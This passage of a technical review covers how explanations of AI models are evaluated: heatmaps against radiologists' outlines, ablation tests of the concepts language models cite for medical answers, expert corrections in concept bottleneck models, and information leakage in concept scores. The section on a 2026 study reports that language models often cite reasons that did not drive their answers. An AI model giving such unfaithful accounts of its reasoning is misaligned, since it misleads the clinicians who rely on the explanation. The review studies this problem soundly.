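Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of choosing a question and then querying the model many times. To learn whether more savings would help, a lender can rerun the model with more savings. In an example with guaranteed accuracy, they test whether changing ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 queries detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms.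 Their formula gives five queries for a single feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works much better for a credit application than for a whole X-ray.

Rougher attributions may be good enough for finding bugs. In the test of "Christianity" and "atheism" described earlier, LIME highlighted the headers of online posts. A developer could check whether the model relied on the headers by removing them, and a false lead would have wasted only some time. Orgad and colleagues give similar examples using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model. Koh and Liang (2017) used them to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. Agia and colleagues (2025) used them to discard harmful demonstrations when training robots, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. But if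 the attributions show nothing suspicious, the developer has learned little about whether the model is sound.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it covers the disease. Arun and colleagues scored their eight methods on a scale from 0 to 1, where a map scores higher for covering the diseased area and lower for highlighting anything else. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate the disease and an "average mask", which marks where the disease appeared most often in earlier patients.

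| | Eight heatmap methods | Average mask | Network trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.596 |

Only one method, XRAI, did significantly better on either task than the average mask, which does not use the patient's X-ray. XRAI scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. Its maps matched the disease best, but it was also one of the methods that failed the scrambling test on both datasets, which means its maps depended too little on what the network had learned. A likely reason is that XRAI's regions follow shapes in the X-ray itself.

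Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the heatmaps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two sets of heatmaps for the collapsed-lung data scored between 0.176 and 0.643 depending on the method, compared with 0.976 for the networks trained to locate the disease. Two networks may diagnose equally well from different cues, and faithful heatmaps should then differ, so low similarity does not by itself show that a heatmap method is unfaithful.

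*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but the point it highlighted most strongly fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the second group. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and localization was worst for small or intricately shaped findings. However, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group did for two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

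Their result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, shows why these scores are hard to interpret. The network detected the devices almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 where 0.5 is guessing, but the hottest point of the heatmap lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Perhaps the network used the device and the coarse heatmap marked the wrong place, which would make the heatmap a bad explanation. Or perhaps the network had learned to detect something that often accompanies a device, such as the position of a patient too ill to stand. The heatmap would then be a good explanation of a model that relies on the wrong evidence, and the low score would be a reason to distrust the model. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the method or the model is at fault.

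A heatmap can also score poorly when neither it nor the network has made a mistake. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explaining network for chest X-rays, points out that radiologists mark an enlarged heart by outlining all of it, while a network may need only the edges to judge its size. A heatmap of the edges would overlap poorly with the outlined area.

High overlap is also inconclusive. The same paper describes a hypothetical network that looks for fractures, with one map that highlights the bones and another that highlights the letter marking the left or right side of the body. A radiologist would find the first map more sensible, but if the network relied on the letter, the second map would be the faithful one and would still get the worse score. A developer could check whether the network uses the letter by covering it and rerunning the network, but computing an overlap score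 doesn't require this test.

The same ambiguity affects a result from three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The maps are therefore unreliable for finding lesions, but they may still accurately show which parts of the scan the network used.

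To check that, researchers have to compare the heatmap with the network's behaviour instead of with a radiologist's outline. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* proposes measuring how closely a heatmap's intensity corresponds to the network's predictions, and applies this to brain tumour scans and COVID-19 chest X-rays. If a hospital only wants to show doctors where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to do that. Its outlines would be more accurate, though they would not explain another network's diagnosis.

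### Reasons cited by language models

When a language model cites clinical concepts to explain an answer, researchers can test the explanation by removing a concept from the question. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six models and 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered the questions and listed the concepts behind each answer, usually five. The researchers then deleted one cited concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causally necessary if the answer changed. By this measure, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary.

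In the paper's worked example, a newborn has facial abnormalities and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini answers that tests would show low parathyroid hormone. Removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the facial abnormalities did not, so of these two concepts, only the heart defect counted as necessary. Two other cited concepts also counted as necessary, "DiGeorge syndrome" (the model's diagnosis) and "hypoparathyroidism" (the answer it chose). Neither appears in the case description printed in the paper, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted or why the answer should have changed.

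Chance is one possibility, because these models can answer the same question differently each time. Bolla and colleagues asked every unaltered question ten times and reported how consistent the answers were, but they describe no control in which they repeated the question in the ablation test without deleting anything. Their own figures allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer | Repeat runs with a different answer, question unaltered |
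|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |

Deleting a cited concept changed OpenBioLLM's answer about as often as rerunning the model with nothing deleted, while chance explains much less of the change in MedGemma's answers. The comparison is only rough because the paper reports the randomness setting for the repeated runs but not for the ablation test. The scores in the table also average 25%, slightly above the headline figure.

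Chance makes the cited concepts look more important than they are, but redundancy makes them look less important. If a patient has a fever, low blood pressure and a positive blood culture, a model might use all three to diagnose sepsis and still reach the same diagnosis without any one of them. The test would then count none of the three as necessary, even though the model's explanation was accurate. The test therefore shows that 76.7% of the cited concepts were not necessary on their own, but not that the models made them up.

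This also affects the paper's most surprising result, that cited concepts were necessary less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then supply plausible reasons. But easy questions may contain more clues than a model needs, and any deletion is more likely to change an uncertain answer. Both effects would produce the same pattern, and both fit the finding that scores were lowest on easy questions and when models answered consistently.

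Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They therefore warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. However, a single model's concept lists overlapped by only 3 to 13% from one run to the next, so the measure may count different wordings of the same concept as different concepts.

The researchers acknowledge that deleting a phrase can leave redundant clues in place or make the case less coherent, and they propose deleting several concepts together in future work. Deleting concepts that the model did not cite would also help, because the findings in a faithful list should at least matter more than those left out.

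## Simulated corrections of a model's concepts

When a radiologist replaces a wrong score in a concept bottleneck model, the grade changes but doesn't necessarily become more accurate. Researchers have mostly studied this with simulations in which a computer, rather than a radiologist, enters the recorded values.

### Knees and birds

The experiments that most later work builds on date from 2020. Koh and colleagues used the 36,369 knee data points with their ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They first compared the models' errors without any corrections:

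| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Bird species, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight, on a shortened grading scale from 0 to 3. The bird figures are the share of photographs the model got wrong. The joint bottleneck was slightly better than the standard network on knees and slightly worse on birds. A difference of 0.023 of a grade would hardly matter to a patient. The sequential model's smaller need for data matters more. It matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the knee data, although someone has to label the concepts in each of those X-rays.

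For the last column, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background during training, and they shuffled these backgrounds for the test. A network that had learned to recognise a cuckoo by the forest path behind it would then fail. The bottleneck models did better because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training. They still got nearly half the birds wrong, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every list of concepts to make a model less dependent on backgrounds.

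Correcting a concept score makes sense only if the score measures what the radiologist thinks it does. On the knee X-rays, the average concept error was about 0.53 in the independent and sequential bottlenecks, against 0.68 for a linear probe on the standard network. On the bird photos, the bottlenecks got about 3% of concepts wrong and the probe 9%. This gap is expected because the bottleneck's encoder trains on the concepts and the standard network doesn't. Still, developers who know which concepts they need have a good reason to train on them from the start.

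Koh and colleagues then simulated the corrections. They used separate X-rays to measure how much correcting each concept improved the grade, then corrected the concepts in that order for every patient, starting with the most helpful. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected, partly because the computer picked the groups at random.

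When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a concept weight of 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, because its concept scores no longer closely matched the recorded findings. Corrections were also less effective when a linear formula replaced the small network that computes the grade, though the models were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. It is awkward for developers, who usually choose a linear formula because people can read it.

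### Why the training scheme matters

The independent model had the highest error of the three bottlenecks when no knee concepts were corrected, but the lowest when all ten were. This is because its label predictor was trained on recorded concepts, while the other two models' predictors were trained on the encoder's scores.

In an invented example, a bone spur adds exactly 1 to a knee's severity. The encoder's scores stay close to 0.5, at 0.6 when there is a spur and 0.4 when there isn't.

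| Label predictor | Severity with the encoder's score of 0.6 | Severity after a correction to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: severity = score | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Sequential: severity = 5 × score − 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The sequential predictor has learned to amplify the small difference between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is right until someone enters a true value, then overshoots. The independent predictor is too low before the correction and exactly right after it. Joint training has the same problem as sequential training. The mismatch is evidently milder in real models, since the sequential knee model improved with corrections.

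On the bird task, Koh and colleagues tried a joint model whose label predictor took probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of raw scores, so that they could enter corrections directly. This raised the error without corrections from 0.199 to 0.224 but made corrections more effective.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also found that independent training generally works best for corrections. On photographs of skin disease, correcting the sequential and joint models increased the average error, whichever concepts the researchers chose. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports similar harm from correcting several concepts and attributes it to extra information hidden in the scores.

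### What the simulated expert knows

These experiments use a computer to simulate an expert who never makes mistakes or tires of answering. In the knee experiments, the simulated expert also knows which concepts are most worth checking. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulated expert makes no mistakes.

The "true" knee findings are less certain than the word suggests. Two radiologists read the grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but only one read the spurs and sclerosis. The Osteoarthritis Initiative also assessed those findings only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues, like earlier researchers, entered zeros for everyone else. Correcting a finding to zero for those patients therefore gives the model information about the grades it is supposed to predict, rather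 than a radiologist's observation.

The bird labels are a bigger problem. The original labels, from untrained crowdworkers, were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows received that label. The simulated expert therefore enters the traits typical of the species, which a person could do only by already knowing the species. Since the full set of labels identifies the species, Shin and colleagues reduced the bird error to zero by correcting all of them. On the skin photographs, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after all corrections.

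With species labels, someone who corrects a concept to match what they see can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most black terns in the collection have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for the birds with white underparts, a correction helped only if it changed the score to black.

Researchers also commonly enter zero for a part of the bird that the photograph doesn't show, as Koh and colleagues describe in their appendix. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on birds for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level because the model treated a hidden black wing as a wing that wasn't black.

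Some recent simulations still use the correct answer to choose the correction. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models that classify a photograph from a written caption. Adding a concept typical of the photograph's true class to the caption raised accuracy on the most error-prone classes by 12.2 to 13.8 points. This shows that the classifier responds to its caption, but a user who knew which concept to add would have little need for the classifier. Shi and colleagues instead used concept labels for each image. Strengthening the scores of the concepts present in an image raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.74% to 87.06%. This fixed 41% of the errors but made 2.67% of the correct answers wrong.

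### Choosing which concept to check

A busy doctor won't check 112 concepts. Shin and colleagues compared rules for choosing which to correct first. Halving the model's error on bird images took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when the computer started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

A score can be uncertain without mattering to the output, so another of their rules estimates how much the answer would change the prediction:

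s = (1 − p) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + p × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the current prediction, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with the concept set to absent and present, and D measures how far apart two predictions are. Among the rules that don't need the true answers in advance, this one did best on the skin photographs, though its advantage over random choice was smaller than on the birds. Sharing a budget of corrections across many cases, so that the hard ones get more, also worked better than allowing each case the same number.

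Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the cost of asking. Their software picks the concept with the highest value of

α × uncertainty + β × influence on the output − γ × cost

and tunes the three weights on separate data. For chest X-rays they set costs of 1, 3 or 10 after consulting experts, because anyone can spot a fracture or a support device but some findings need a radiologist. The method beat a fixed order of questions on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, since the paper's abstract puts it at 5 to 10% after five answers and its results section at 20 to 25%.

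In one of their examples, a photograph shows a bird with closed wings and its tail in shadow, and the software requests the colour under the tail and the shape of the wing. The simulation can take both from the species record, but a person looking at the photograph can't see either feature. This is a weakness in the whole approach, because the model's uncertainty is a good guide to which features to ask about only where the expert can see something that the model missed.

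*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the label predictor with a set of small decision trees and uses them to pick combinations of up to three concepts to correct. On the birds with changed backgrounds, the trees were as accurate after seven such corrections as a linear predictor was after 30. Without corrections, the trees were less accurate than the linear predictor (47.9% against 51.8%), so they suit settings where someone will reliably check the concepts.

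### When the expert may be wrong

A sensible system would also take account of how good the expert is. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model on past cases that include the expert's own answers. In training, a wrong prediction by the model costs 1. Asking the expert costs λ, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

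λ + chance that the expert is wrong < chance that the model is wrong

With λ = 0.1 and a 30% chance that the model has misread a bone spur, consulting a radiologist is worthwhile if the radiologist errs 15% of the time, but not if they err 25% of the time.

For one sparrow, the system asked about only five of the 112 concepts and got the species right, although some of the simulated answers were wrong. Across the bird collection, however, concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and asking about concepts as well as species was no better than asking about species alone. The test put concepts at a disadvantage, because the simulated expert could give wrong answers about a wing but always gave the right species. Koh and colleagues instead had in mind a user who can see the wing colour but can't name the bird. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds the option of combining the model's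 judgement with the expert's instead of choosing between them.

Experts can also be unsure of their corrections. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, simulated this on chest X-rays by entering values between 0 and 1 instead of a firm 0 or 1. Even mild uncertainty greatly reduced the benefit of corrections. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in the training labels did harm.

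Another program could supply the concept values, as in *ReCAP* (2026), where a concept predictor abstains when its uncertainty is too high. Querying the predictor again doesn't help, because it always returns the same value for the same image.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Of these, 72 used the bird collection and only six used the knee X-rays. They therefore built artificial tasks in which they know the true concepts and the exact rule linking those concepts to the answer.

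In the first task, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. An unrestricted network was right 88% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck model with the right list of concepts.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
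| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The fallible expert helped the model most when it answered only one question. Its answers were wrong one time in five, so further answers probably replaced some correct concept scores with wrong ones. After this expert had corrected every concept, the bottleneck model performed worse than the unrestricted network.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time, yet it was almost useless. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, and it did no better than chance on that concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the benefits switched too. A hospital choosing someone to check a model would therefore learn little from that person's average accuracy.

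They also tested an incomplete list of concepts. The training pictures showed six of ten foot shapes, and the list named only those six. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model's accuracy stayed about two points below the unrestricted network's, because nobody could enter a foot shape that wasn't on the list. The model correctly classified about 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the others. When software chose or labelled the concepts, perfect corrections usually reduced accuracy. With a list written by a language model, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

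The second task is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are the rules that each row, column and block must contain every digit once. The model has to be right on 99% of the boards it decides, and it passes the boards it doesn't decide to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work saved as the share of boards the model decides, minus the average share of rules that the person checks.

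The bottleneck model saved 79.8% of the work with no checking and 81.9% with up to three checks per deferred board, but the increase was not statistically significant. With every rule checked, it saved 74.5%, because the label predictor still had low confidence on many invalid boards that broke only a few rules. The unrestricted network saved 2.6%.

With blurrier images, the bottleneck model's saving without checks fell to 58.8%, though each concept score became only a few points less accurate. Across 27 rules, these small losses in accuracy raised the share of boards with at least one wrong score from a quarter to more than half.

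The large advantage over the unrestricted network probably depends on the task, since a board is valid only if all 27 rules hold. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results for checking that official forms are complete. Diagnostic criteria are rarely so strict, because a patient can have severe arthritis without every listed finding.

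## Hidden information in concept scores

Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives an X-ray a score of 0.83 for "bone spur". A radiologist who agrees that there is a spur has nothing to correct. But the label predictor uses the exact score, which can depend on other things in the X-ray. The encoder might give about 0.83 to knees with a spur and a narrow joint space, and about 0.95 to knees with a spur and a normal joint space. The radiologist would read both scores as "spur present", while the label predictor could use the difference to adjust the grade. This is called leakage, and it means the list of findings no longer fully explains the decision.

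High accuracy doesn't rule out hidden information in concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that classify computer-generated pictures of solid shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model stayed as accurate as before, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. Hardly any concept changed between present and absent, so the corrections mostly rounded the scores, for example from 0.83 to 1. In the second model, rounding removed information that the label predictor relied on. That model's training had given concept errors only a tenth as much weight as the first model's had.

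### More in the score than the concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the knee model to one finding at a time. A model given the true value of a single finding predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. A jointly trained bottleneck with a single score had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 for a bottleneck with all ten scores. The score must have carried information about the grade that the finding does not contain.

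Sequential training, where the encoder never sees the grade, may also have this problem, although Margeloiu and colleagues reported that it did not. In their results, the sequential model had a lower error than the true finding in nine of the ten cases and tied in the tenth. Its error was lower by about 0.05 on average.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) offers a likely explanation. The researchers built a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", with data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always false, so a label predictor that used only their true values could do no better than 50%. The model's label predictor scored 69%, although the researchers had trained the encoder without the odd/even labels.

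This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might score 0.10 where the 0 scores 0.01. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the label predictor can use the difference to help identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked information this way, and that the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

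An incomplete concept set makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the label when they have the same sign, but otherwise it depends on the third number, so the two concepts alone allow only a guess. Predictions from the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed score for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably capture that concept and sometimes carried information about the named concepts instead.

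A concept encoder may also use the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the bird concepts and found that the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird and the map for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. They caution that saliency methods may be unsuited to this task, and the tests described earlier support that caution. But the finding is plausible because every bird of a species has the same recorded concepts in this collection, so an encoder could get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

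*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* tests this more directly by altering features that should be irrelevant to a concept and checking whether the prediction changes. Many models in practical use failed this test. A bone spur score with this fault could be right for typical patients but unreliable for those with a spur in an otherwise healthy knee.

### Two forms of leakage

Researchers use *mutual information* to define leakage precisely. It is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here, I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and y is the label.

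- **Leakage between concepts** occurs when I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). For example, the bone spur score carries more information about joint space narrowing than the presence of a spur does.
- **Task leakage** occurs when I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y). Here the bone spur score carries more information about the grade than the presence of a spur does.

The comparison with the true concept matters because spurs, narrowing and high grades occur together in real patients. A good spur score should therefore carry some information about narrowing and grade, and only information beyond what the true spur concept carries counts as leakage.

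Parisini and colleagues tested what causes leakage. It increased when training gave little weight to concept errors and when an unrestricted number represented a yes-or-no concept. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A label predictor too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine, because the encoder distorts its scores to compensate for what a linear formula cannot express. This may explain a result that puzzled Koh and colleagues, whose knee model responded less well to corrections when a linear formula computed the grade. Developers choose linear formulas so that people can read the weights, but the weights are less useful if the scores they multiply have changed meaning.

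### Whether some leakage is necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against treating leakage as a defect to remove, as most researchers have, because concept lists are usually incomplete. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to list every property that a future task will need. Automatically generated lists have gaps too, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. If the list omits something the task label depends on, a model without leakage loses accuracy, which users are unlikely to accept.

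Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. They are easiest to state for a model with a side channel, where r stands for the numbers in that channel and x for the image.

- **Sufficiency:** I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). For someone who already knows the true concepts, the side channel is as informative about the label as the whole image.
- **Localisation:** whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label is in its own score, which a correction replaces, and not in the side channel.

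The paper's main example is a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Its training penalized errors that remain after all the concepts are corrected, a penalty that Marcou and colleagues later adapted. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same concepts. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and correcting them still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which inputs had the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the ordinary bottleneck trained from different random starting points.

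The paper concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. One answer is that five large weights can match even when hundreds of smaller ones determine the outcome. The leaky model was right about 26 percentage points more often, so the unnamed numbers must have determined the outcome in many cases, and a user reading the 22 concepts would not know which cases those were.

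The bird result also supports the argument about incomplete lists less than it seems. On a similar task with 22 bird concepts, Marcou and colleagues found that a linear formula given the true concept values identified 84.9% of the birds, while strict bottleneck models identified only 48 to 49%. Most of the strict models' errors therefore came from predicting the listed concepts incorrectly, not from gaps in the list. Their animal photographs support the argument better. The true values of nine concepts identified only 76.2% of the animals, so their model with a side channel, which identified 91.8%, must have used information outside the list.

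### Corrections that make a prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga conceded that, even when leakage is benign, whether correcting a concept helps also depends on how the label predictor uses what it receives. A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the two conditions do not guarantee that a correction helps.

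Their theorem shows, in effect, that meeting the conditions puts no limit on the harm. For any amount of harm and any tolerance for missing the sufficiency condition, however small, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency to within the tolerance, but whose average squared error rises by more than that amount when a user replaces the predicted concept with its true value.

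The proof constructs such a model. In a medical version with invented figures, severity is 1 for a bone spur plus 10 for a cyst, and cysts are not on the concept list. The side channel holds a single number r, which is 0 if the spur score matches the true state of the cyst (both 0 or both 1) and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can then infer the cyst by comparing r with the spur score. Suppose a patient has a spur but no cyst, so the true severity is 1, and the encoder misses the spur:

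| | Spur score | r | Inferred cyst | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | Absent | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | Present | 11 |

The radiologist is right about the spur, but r stays the same, so her correction makes the label predictor infer a cyst that isn't there. The error grows from 1 to 10.

No developer would design this model, and the theorem doesn't show how often training produces anything like it. The harm is unlimited only because the proof sets no limit on the missing concept's effect. On a real scale from 0 to 4, the grade can't be wrong by more than four. The theorem also doesn't establish what happens when sufficiency holds exactly. Still, it shows that meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee that corrections are safe.

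Verghese and colleagues use the term "partial harm" for harm after a user has corrected only some concepts, and distinguish it from harm that remains after the user has corrected every concept. Partial harm matters more in practice because a busy doctor will check a few concepts and leave the rest.

It can occur with no leakage at all. Suppose a lender's model computes c₁ − c₂, where c₁ is 1 for an applicant with a steady income and c₂ is 1 for one with high debt. The formula is exactly right, the two concepts are all that matters, and each score is a plain 0 or 1. An applicant has neither a steady income nor high debt, but the model predicts both:

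| | c₁ | c₂ | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan officer corrects c₁ only | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Loan officer corrects both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two errors had cancelled out, so correcting one exposed the other. Better training of the label predictor could not prevent this, because −1 is the right output for an applicant who really has high debt and no steady income. The loan officer has to check both concepts, or at least look further when a correction moves the output in a surprising direction.

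### Training against harmful corrections

Training can do more about harm that comes from the way a model combines its scores with a side channel. Verghese and colleagues simulate a user who works through the concepts in random order. At a random point in the sequence, the computer corrects one more concept and compares the error before and after:

penalty = max(0, error after − error before)

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or makes no difference. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept encoder, so the model can't reduce it by distorting its concept scores.

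They first tried this on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones, where they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either penalty, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. When errors after a full correction were penalised, correcting every concept improved results on average, but correcting only some could still make them worse. Adding the new penalty reduced the worst harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%.

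A more realistic test used the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction for each model. Harm was more common when the concept set left more about the species unexplained. With only the penalty for errors after a full correction, 91.2% of the orders passed through a state worse than no correction. The new penalty reduced this to 51.4%, and accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%.

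Those percentages overstate the problem, because any increase in average error, however small, counted as harm. The worst partial harm averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. On this scale, an increase of 0.0054 is like lowering the model's probability for the right species from 80% to 79.6%. But these are averages over all the test photographs, and a correction could do much more damage in a single case. Some of the harm may also come from the labels. The simulated user entered the labels recorded for each photograph, which Koh and colleagues had found too unreliable to use without first taking a majority for each species.

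### What a user can infer from a leaky model

In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly also change the model's estimate of spread. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with the same incomplete set of concepts would explain no more and be less accurate.

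Both points hold, but for different uses of the scores. A high bone spur score is still a prediction that there is a spur, and a radiologist can check that on the X-ray even if the score carries other information. But she can't conclude that the listed findings are the reason for the grade, or learn from the model how strongly a finding is related to the disease. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a predicted probability of "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well even if tremors themselves are not strongly correlated with it in the data.

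An auditor with access to labelled cases can do more. One test is to train a separate predictor on the true concepts and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the model does better, as with the animal photographs, it must be using something outside the list. Another is to measure the leakage in each score. For task leakage, Parisini and colleagues use

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If that uncertainty is 1 bit, the true presence of a spur removes 0.2 bits of it and the spur score removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. A similar measure compares pairs of concepts. An auditor of a lender could adapt the idea to check whether a "high debt for income" score carries more information about an applicant's sex than the actual debt and income do.

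The task measure correlated with how much accuracy models lost when the researchers corrected every concept (0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions). Trying corrections is a cruder test for leakage. As Parisini and colleagues say, a model can respond well to corrections and still have leakage. But a poor response doesn't always reveal leakage, as they also claim. In the earlier example of a sequential model, the label predictor had learned to amplify scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so a correction overshot even though the scores encoded only whether a spur was present.

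### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the label predictor receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. Unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as it should. But rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, so a doubtful spur and an obvious one get the same score. The paper's solution is to run the encoder several times with small random changes, round the scores each time, and average the resulting predictions.

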